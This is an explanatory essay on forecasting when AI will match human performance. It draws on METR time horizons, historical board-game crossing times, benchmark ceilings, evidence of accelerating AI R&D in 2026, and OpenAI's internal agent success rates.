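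However, difficulty for machines rises unevenly with the time tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log-odds. They estimated that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

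This means that part of the progress after GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, was less impressive than it looks on the graph. But the flat stretch can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised tasks. Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months, all above the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

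Nguyen and Fithian's comparison of curves weakens the human-relative results. METR's main method gives each model its own slope. A simpler version, which METR's researchers had also tried, gives all models the same slope and varies only the intercept. Nguyen and Fithian tested both on tasks left out of the fitting, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. If models differ little in slope, the unusually flat curve of Opus 4.5 was mostly noise, and so was its lead over people on tasks lasting hundreds of thousands of years.

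## How long machines took to pass from beginner to best human

Time horizons for software go back only to 2019, but board games have a record of more than half a century, which shows when machines reached a beginner's level and when they passed the best person. AI Impacts has dated these milestones for several tasks.

The method needs a task with the same measure of performance for people and machines. The crossing time is the time between a machine first matching a beginner and one first beating the best person. If most tasks had similar crossing times, then once machines reached beginner level at a new task, a forecaster could add the usual crossing time to estimate when they would beat the best person.

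| Task | Measure | Lower mark | Upper mark | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | Beginner (800), 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | Results against people | Beginner, about 1956 | About level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Ranks and match results | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
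| StarCraft (a video game of strategy) | Results against people | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) | Cases caught and healthy eyes cleared | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | About 20 |
| ImageNet | Error rate with five guesses | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Depending on the task, machines took from 3 years (ImageNet) to about 49 years (chess) to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human. If machines had reached beginner level at some other task in 2023, they would surpass the best human in 2026 at the ImageNet pace, or in 2072 at the chess pace. The forecast therefore depends mostly on which past task the new one resembles.

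### How firm the dates are

There is little evidence for when machines reached the lower levels of skill. For chess, AI Impacts took the 1957 rating of 800 from a graph in a book by Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The 1957 program was probably the first that could play a complete game, so machines may have played like beginners as soon as they could play at all.

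Early Go programs did not enter tournaments, so they had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) instead relies on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki, which suggest only that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The earliest known program dates from 1968, so programs took between 30 and 49 years to go from beginner to best human.

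AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that machines had reached beginner level by 1956 from a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television that year and that impressed IBM's shareholders. By 1962 the program had apparently beaten a player who went on to become Connecticut champion, so that date can't be more than a few years too early. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the date for beginner level on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought someone could have written a program to beat a new player as soon as the game came out.

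An error of five years matters little when the crossing took 40 years, but it can more than double a crossing time of three. The ImageNet beginner mark is the median of five volunteers, whose error rates ranged from 11% to 26%. The winning program of 2011 had already matched the weakest of them. The upper mark is one trained person's error rate of 5.1%, but the later comparison with five trained people suggests that models did not match them until about 2020, which would make the crossing eight years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent attempt at the same method, sets the beginner mark at twice the trained person's error rate and the superhuman mark at half of it, which gives a crossing of four years, from 2013 to 2017.

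Deciding when machines passed the best human at a game also takes some judgment. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902. Many people would choose 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but AI Impacts didn't use that date because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. Using 1997 would shorten the time from beginner to best human to 40 years.

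AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in May 2017. That October, a new version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games, which makes it about 363 points stronger by the Elo formula. The new version would be weaker than Ke Jie only if the May version was more than 363 points below him, which is very unlikely because the May version had just beaten him.

The StarCraft mark is weaker. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a professional 5–0, but he ranked about 13th in that year's main competition, so it had not beaten the best player. Many observers also complained that it won because it could give commands faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right.

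The eye-disease case has no measure of beginner performance. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, averages the results of 14 eye specialists, who caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% and cleared 83.5%. Google's program of 2016 caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson estimates that machines took about ten years to cross the human range, but the two programs are twenty years apart. That period covers only the last step, from slightly worse than a specialist to about as good or slightly better.

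### The village idiot and Einstein

These data bear on an old dispute about how quickly machines would pass through the human range. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal only with other people. On a line that included mice, chimpanzees and every possible mind, the two would be almost at the same point, because their brains have the same parts, with at most minor genetic differences. A chimpanzee's brain is far more different from either.

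Others drew a conclusion about time from this claim about the design of brains. If the village idiot and Einstein are so close together, a machine that took decades to reach the village idiot's level might pass Einstein's almost at once. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander illustrates this with a machine that reaches mouse level in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. Alexander had found the argument convincing until he saw AI Impacts' data on chess and Go.

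AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide compared with the range below it, at least when measured by performance. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. On many tasks, some people fail completely. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

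AI Impacts also explains how similar brains could perform so differently. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and they impair brains much as breaking a random part usually makes a machine work worse. If a hundred identical machines each had one random part broken, their output would vary widely even though their designs were almost the same. AI Impacts therefore warns that we can learn little from variation between people about how hard it is to build a better mind.

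Other measurements make the range of human ability look narrower. A participant in the online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites a 1935 survey by the psychologist David Wechsler, which compared people on abilities measured on scales with a true zero. The best and worst of a thousand people usually differed by a factor of only two or three.

The same data can even give different answers depending on whether the gaps are measured by subtraction or division. Another participant cites a study from the 1960s that counted how many attempts different learners needed before they could reliably pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best people needed 138. Subtraction makes the gap between the children and the best people (622) slightly smaller than the gap between the monkeys and the children (710). Division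 makes it much larger, because the best people learned 5.5 times as fast as the children, who learned only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. Some of the gap between the children and the best people is due to age, so it doesn't cleanly measure differences between adults.

*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* resolves part of the disagreement by separating learning from performance. Magnus Carlsen, who holds the record chess rating, has played for several hours a day since he was five. Someone who has never practised would lose to him badly even if they could learn almost as fast. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that people have similar capacities to learn, and AI Impacts could also be right that their performance varies widely. A forecast of when machines will match experts at a task is about performance, so AI Impacts' version of the range is the relevant one.

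### Why width does not settle the time

Machines can cross even a wide range of human skill in little time. The time they take is the width of the range divided by the speed at which they improve, which depends on how much people invest, how fast computers get, and which methods people use.

*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) estimates that chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points each time their computing power doubled. At that rate, crossing the 2,080 points between beginner and best human through faster hardware alone would take 35 to 69 doublings, or 70 to 139 years if computing power doubles every two years. The actual crossing took 49 years, so better programs or extra spending must have contributed. Grace also estimates, very roughly, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. A program that gained 300 points per doubling of computing power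 would cross the same range in seven doublings, or 14 years.

A new method can also change the pace of progress partway through the human range. Go programs improved gradually for decades, and by September 2015 none had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, then passed through the entire human range in a single training run. AI Impacts does not count such runs separately, because its crossing times measure how long research took, not how long a finished method needs to learn.

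The time machines spent below the human range varied just as much. Chess programs played at beginner level almost from the start, then took 49 years to reach the level of the best human. Image recognition systems took at least 14 years to match an untrained person and then about three more to match a trained one. Image recognition therefore seems to fit the pattern people inferred from Yudkowsky's argument, with slow progress up to the human range and fast progress through it, while chess seems to fit the opposite pattern.

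Alexander suggests that machines passed slowly from beginner to best human in chess because evolution did not prepare people for the game. A beginner plays almost as badly as possible, so a program can reach that level easily. People see well without training, so even an untrained person's sight is hard for a machine to match. This explanation fits Moravec's paradox, but Alexander points out that driving is an exception. Driving relies on sight and movement, yet in 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

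Alexander's other explanation is that a machine's overall score can hide very uneven abilities. A self-driving car may have faster reflexes than any person and never get lost, but cope badly with ice or an animal on the road. Its average performance then stays within the human range for years, although it may not drive like any particular human. Alexander still found it surprising that such averages fall within the human range so often.

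### What the sample leaves out

AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its well-documented cases are board games, which may be unusual. Progress was also slow in limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years between a program that was better than the average player, in 1997, and one that was practically unbeatable, in 2015. Backgammon took about two decades. Grace found few clear cases in which machines went from beginner to best human within years, and the most obvious were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

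Tasks that machines have not yet mastered have no completion time to measure, and leaving them out makes the passage from beginner to best human look quicker than it is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) puts robots' success rate on real household tasks at only 12% as of 2026. AI Impacts cites a roboticist's estimate that robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the remaining distance to human level in 20 years.

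The omission affects recent tasks most. Suppose machines reach beginner level at two new tasks every year, and matching the best human then always takes five years for one task and 40 for the other. The average crossing takes 22.5 years. But among crossings that started after 1986, all those finished by 2026 took five years, because the slow ones are still unfinished. Someone who compared these with older crossings would wrongly conclude that crossings had become much faster.

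Researchers also chose the milestones after they knew what the machines had done, and often from whatever records had survived. This makes it easy to pick milestones that suit a conclusion, although AI Impacts tried to avoid this. For example, it preferred the later of the two starting dates for chess because that date made the human range look narrower, which worked against its own argument.

It is also unclear whether narrow programs are a good guide to general ones. In 2015 Grace argued that a general system would probably pass through the human range slowly too. If it combined many narrow skills, and each rose gradually through that range at a different time, its overall performance would not jump. Grace allowed that general systems might depend more than chess programs did on better algorithms or more data, and might gain more from extra hardware. A general system also applies what it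 learns on one task to others, which a chess program cannot do, so one improvement can raise its performance on many tasks at once.

### Language models since 2022

Language models have provided the first crossing times for systems that can attempt almost any written task. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that on some recent benchmarks, models went from poor scores to beating human test-takers, often experts, within a short period. The table gives four measurements, the third of which comes from METR's original software tasks:

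| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39%, slightly above skilled non-experts, late 2023 | 87.7%, above experts, December 2024 | About 1 year |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Silver-medal standard, 28 points of 42, 2024 | Gold-medal standard, 35 points of 42, 2025 | 1 year |
| Software tasks | 50% horizon of about 8 minutes, November 2023 | 137 minutes, past the 98 at which paid professionals succeed half the time, August 2025 | Under 2 years |
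| 30 technical and scientific benchmarks combined | Average human, December 2022 | Expert in the field, May 2025 | About 2.4 years |

In mathematics, the conditions also became harder for the machines. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems ran for days. In 2025, Google DeepMind's model worked from the problems as written, within the contestants' time limit.

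The last row comes from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which fitted a straight line to the leading models' capabilities on the joint scale and dated the points where it passed each human group. Experts are 1.99 units above average humans on that scale, and top performers are another 1.99 units above experts. At a steady pace, the second gap should take as long as the first, so the Lab's line reaches top performers in October 2027, just under five years after it passes average humans. But the top performers' level is based on only two scores, and the five-year figure applies better to technical exams than to work in general.

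None of these measurements runs from a true beginner to the best person, so comparing them directly with the 49 years for chess would exaggerate the difference. A fairer comparison is with the chess range from an average player to a professional, rated 1500 and 2200 in AI Impacts' source. At the average pace of about 42 points a year, machines would have needed roughly 16 years to cover those 700 points. Language models went from average human to expert on the combined benchmarks in about 2.4 years, nearly seven times as fast.

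Margondai and colleagues conclude that where machines have passed experts, they have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years. Counting only the cases where machines have passed experts favors fast crossings. GPQA, for example, has existed only since 2023, so it could not yet have shown a crossing that took ten years. Test designers also choose questions that current models fail, so models start with low scores on each new test. The results are also not independent of one another. The speed-up that Epoch AI found with reasoning models is documented mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers during training.

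Even so, these problems can't turn a two-year crossing into a twenty-year one. The combined benchmarks include older tests, and experts did score below the later models on GPQA. For written tasks with clear answers, the recent measurements fit the ImageNet crossing better than the board game crossings. Machines that have reached an ordinary person's level on such a task will probably match experts within a few years. Crossings could still be slow, as they were in board games, for tasks where progress is slower, such as physical work. But the board game programs came from small research efforts using much weaker computers.

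Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. He added that crossing it still took less than 7% of AI's 75 years of development, or about five years. That is far longer than the single day in Alexander's illustration, but much shorter than the decades machines took to learn chess and Go.

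## Projecting when the remaining gap will close

Past crossing times suggest only a wide range for a new task, from a few years to several decades. A forecaster who has measured how far a machine is from a human mark, and how fast it is improving, can narrow that range. The basic calculation is

time remaining = distance / rate

It works only on a scale where progress has been steady. For time horizons, that means counting doublings. If the current horizon is H, the target is T and the doubling time is D, then

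time remaining = D × log2(T / H)

In November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At that pace, models would reach it in 9.5 months, or around September 2027.

### How an error in the human mark changes the date

If the true target is k times as long as the forecaster thought, the time remaining becomes

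D × log2(kT / H) = D × log2(T / H) + D × log2(k)

The error therefore delays the date by log2(k) doubling times, no matter how far away the target is. The table compares the November 2026 pace with the seven-month doubling time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the revised version of Kwa and colleagues' study.

| Error factor k | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
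|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |

Errors of these sizes are realistic. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in METR's human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outsiders on some tasks. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortened Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of about eleven, which delays the projected date by about a year at the current pace. Naam, who thinks horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work, accepts that even a hundredfold error amounts to only about seven doublings.

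If METR's recorded times are ten times too long for every task, the effect on the projected date depends on the target. If the target is one of those tasks, the horizon and the target are overstated by the same factor, so the date doesn't change. But if the target is a month of an experienced engineer's work, only the horizon is overstated, and the date moves later by the time the horizon takes to grow tenfold.

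An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast more when the target is further away. Using seven months instead of 3.6 delays the working-month target by 9 months, which is less than the effect of a tenfold error in the human mark. It delays the target of a working year (2,000 hours), which is 6.2 doublings away, by 21 months. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends mostly on the human mark when the target is near and on the doubling time when it is distant.

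### When the score has a ceiling

Test scores need a different calculation because they can't keep doubling. When a machine's score rises from 80% to 90% in a year, its log-odds rise by 0.81, from ln(80/20) = 1.39 to ln(90/10) = 2.20. At that pace, the score reaches 95% about 11 months later.

That calculation assumes that a perfect performer would score 100%. If wrong official answers limit the score to 93%, the machine will never reach 95% by giving correct answers. Its past progress also needs recalculating. With a ceiling c, the log-odds of success on the sound questions are

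ln(score / (c − score))

The machine went from ln(80/13) = 1.82 to ln(90/3) = 3.40, a gain of 1.58, so its underlying progress was about twice as fast as it looked.

The next two years would look like a sharp slowdown, even if the machine kept improving at exactly this pace:

| Year | Success on sound questions | Recorded score | Gain in log-odds if the forecaster assumes a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
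| 0 | 86.0% | 80.0% | |
| 1 | 96.8% | 90.0% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 92.9% | 0.07 |

SWE-bench Verified may be a real example. Its best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but its faulty problems set a limit of about 84%. The gain in log-odds was about three and a half times as large measured against that limit as against 100%. That multiple is probably too high, because models that had seen the problems in training could score above the limit.

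A human baseline that is too low makes machines appear to reach parity too early. On the same invented test, unprepared volunteers might score 85% and prepared specialists 92%. The machine would pass the volunteers 4 months after the first measurement and the specialists after 20 months, so a forecaster who used the volunteers' score as the baseline would announce parity 16 months too soon. On ImageNet, the first claims of superhuman accuracy were about five years early.

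Small errors in the human score also matter more near the ceiling. If the specialists' true score were 91% instead of 92%, the machine would pass them about five months sooner. One point is within the margin of error of most human baselines, including the better ImageNet one. When people score that close to the ceiling, switching to a harder test will make the projected date more reliable than refining the projection will.

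Scores on a replacement test aren't comparable with scores on the original. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no one can forecast how much later models will score on tests that don't exist yet. Scales that join easy and hard tasks, such as time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), avoid this problem as long as someone keeps adding harder tasks.

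### Which curve to extend

The doubling time could stay constant, but it could also shrink, perhaps because better AI speeds up AI research, or grow, perhaps because companies run short of money or computing power. In every case, the table starts from a 27-hour horizon and the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Assumption | Two doublings (108 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | Ten doublings (about 14 working years) |
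|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 6.8 months | 17 months | 23 months |
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 22 months | 36 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 7.6 months | 29 months | 57 months |

The fastest and slowest curves are only about three weeks apart after two doublings, but almost three years apart after ten. The fastest curve would go through infinitely many doublings within 36 months, so it can't literally hold for that long.

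A curve that levels off is just as hard to recognise early. Logistic growth towards a maximum horizon looks exponential at first, and when the horizon reaches half its maximum, it is only a factor of two below the exponential. METR's 95% interval for a single model, Opus 4.5, extended about that far on either side of the estimate. Measuring several models narrows the uncertainty, but much of the remaining growth may be over by then.

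Epoch AI compared how well eight curves predicted four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. On three of the measures, curves that bend upwards predicted better than a single straight line. But several of these curves did about equally well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

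The first models released after a forecast can also mislead. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve for time horizons, which showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's results for GPT-5, one reader took the model's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the curve. Late that year, Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes, about three doublings short. Yet by Naam's figures, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve had shown.

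A total can also appear to grow faster than exponentially when it combines two steady trends with different growth rates. Todd shows this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* with the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the overall growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. If both companies continued on their trends, the overall rate would stop rising at about tenfold.

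Since the data fit several curves, forecasters also rely on arguments about what causes progress. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* predicted that doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain seemed to come from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and that expansion has to slow once the training takes up a large share of a company's computing budget. The essay acknowledged that AI might instead speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, although the predicted period lasts another year.

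In all these arguments, a doubling counts as the same amount of progress wherever it occurs, which Lewis disputes. Unlike a forecast of "human-level AI", a forecast of when models will complete month-long software tasks avoids most of this problem, because its target is a task length rather than an amount of intelligence.

### Whether the rate has changed

Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that these models both started at a higher level and improved faster. It doesn't attribute this to reasoning alone, because developers were also expanding reinforcement learning and using more computing power for each answer. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no speedup, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

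It is less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A gap that would have taken 24 months to close at the old rate would take 12 months at twice that rate, about 18 months at 1.3 times and 8 months at three times.

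The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributes this lower figure either to the index understating Anthropic's earlier acceleration or to other developers tuning their models more closely to benchmarks.

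Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate. Unreleased internal models make that argument hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the points well. In that case, the two-year gap would take about 15 months to close instead of 12, not counting whatever the jump had already covered.

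The cause of the acceleration affects which curve to extend. METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months, but was not confident. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

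In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposed a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training arrived, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. If so, its models should keep improving at the new pace without accelerating further. Naam also thinks that much of the speedup was Anthropic catching up, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the speedup to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

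METR's horizons for public models give this explanation some support, because their doubling time was no shorter in November 2026 than in January. But METR changed the tasks in between, and the horizons leave out the unreleased models that the Anthropic estimate partly depends on.

Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic as saying the report "is missing too much". METR also lists limits that full publication wouldn't remove. The earlier period may have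 been unusually slow and the tasks are easy to check, both of which could exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which could hide some of it.

METR's work is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than they did in 2024 and 2025, but much weaker evidence that the pace will keep rising. A reasonable projection therefore bases its central date on the recent pace and gives a range that allows for further acceleration or a return to the older pace.

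### Asking researchers how far their field has come

Before researchers had joint scales or time horizons, the economist Robin Hanson used a simpler method in *AI Progress Estimate*. From 2012 to 2017 he asked people with about twenty years' experience in a field of AI how much of the distance to human level the field had covered in that time. He asked about each field as it was defined twenty years earlier, so that respondents would not choose the areas that had since done well.

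Dividing 20 years by the share covered gives the total time required. An answer of 5% implies 400 years, of which 380 remain.

| Field | Year of answer | Share covered in 20 years | Human level at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | Less than 1% | After 3990 |
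| Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | |

Hanson concluded from the early answers that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. He later gave The Blaze a median date of about 2150. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts calculated a median of 2392 from his full set of about fifteen answers.

AI Impacts also asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016, and the median of the 107 usable answers was 2056. Much of the difference came from experience. The median was 2162 among the eight people with at least twenty years in their field and 2044 among the 69 with less than ten. The newer researchers may have overrated recent work, but most progress may also have been recent, in which case they had seen the field at its faster pace. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress was speeding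 up.

The distant dates have already proved wrong for some fields. Melanie Mitchell, who gave the 5% for analogical reasoning, later helped design the ConceptARC puzzles, which test abstract reasoning. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher on them than people did, though it relied more often than people on rules the designers had not intended. Language models also matched or beat experts on many written exams by 2025, almost seventy years before the date implied for natural language processing. The pessimism about robots has been more accurate, since they still fail at most household tasks.

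The method went wrong mainly because it assumed that progress would continue in a straight line. A quantity that has reached 5% of human level and doubles every two years needs only 4.3 more doublings, which take less than nine years, not the 380 years that a straight line gives. The respondents also had no common unit for the distance, so the result depended heavily on small differences in judgement, and answering 10% instead of 5% brings the date forward by 200 years.

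### How to state a projection

Readers can check a projection later only if it specifies its human mark, ceiling, curve and range. The range should usually be wide. In January 2026 one of the main authors of the time horizon work wrote, in a note for METR, that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The interval that Lee reports for Claude Opus 4.6 alone covers more than a year of progress at the current pace. This checklist uses the working-month example:

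| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and success rate | Software tasks with checkable answers, completed half the time |
| Human mark | Work that takes a skilled person, new to the project, 167 hours |
| Starting point | 27 hours, November 2026 |
| Ceiling | None on task length, but the test needs enough tasks longer than 167 hours and few faulty ones. For a percentage score, give the estimated maximum and its source |
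| Curve | A constant doubling time of 3.6 months |
| Central date | September 2027 |
| Range from errors in human times | May 2027 to January 2028, if the times are wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way |
| Date at a slower pace | June 2028, if the doubling time is seven months |
| Date for a stricter human mark | September 2028, if the mark is an engineer who knows the project and works ten times as fast |
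| Result that would count against it | No public model above 54 hours by late June 2027, which would mean a doubling time of at least seven months |

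## Checking a projection against real work and past forecasts

The working-month projection is for machines succeeding half the time on software tasks with checkable answers. An employer is more likely to ask when a machine could do a month of an engineer's actual work. If machines do worse at actual work than on test tasks of the same length, the projected date may be too early for that work even if it is right for the tests.

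### OpenAI's records of its own research

AI companies have the most detailed evidence of how AI performs on real work, because their researchers give tasks to coding agents (models that write and run programs on their own) throughout the day. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents succeed. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

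These task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take, not measured times. In a September report, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be from 37% to 57%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the November comparison used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

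Excluding tasks with human help makes a large difference. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. According to the same report, OpenAI had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two findings are compatible because the intern works under human direction. Agents that usually fail a three-hour task alone can finish longer ones if someone corrects them along the way.

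Success also varied widely by kind of work. The figures below are for 1 August to 18 October. The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Those for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

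| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

These figures don't measure the distance from human level, because OpenAI had no human baseline. Its researchers would also fail at some of the tasks, or ask a colleague for help. METR's contractors succeeded less than half the time on tests longer than about 98 minutes, so a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours may not be far below a newcomer's.

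Despite the agents' failures, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). This doesn't show that the model is as good an engineer, because a fast assistant that can work on many tasks at once may be worth more than a reliable one who can't.

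Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 the share was 26%, and Claude did none of the measured tasks entirely on its own.

### Do tests overstate task length 30-fold?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such data to argue that time-horizon charts are badly misleading about work. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon. By Naam's reading, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

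Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This adjustment is reasonable because, if one request in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to record an 80% success rate.

Naam then compares these lengths with projections from tests. The projections use a rule of thumb that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The table converts those gaps into delays using the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November.

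| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Gap between projection and real work | 33-fold | 41-fold |
| Delay | 18 months | 19 months |
| Gap left if insiders are ten times as fast as the people METR timed | 3.3-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Delay left | 6 months | 7 months |

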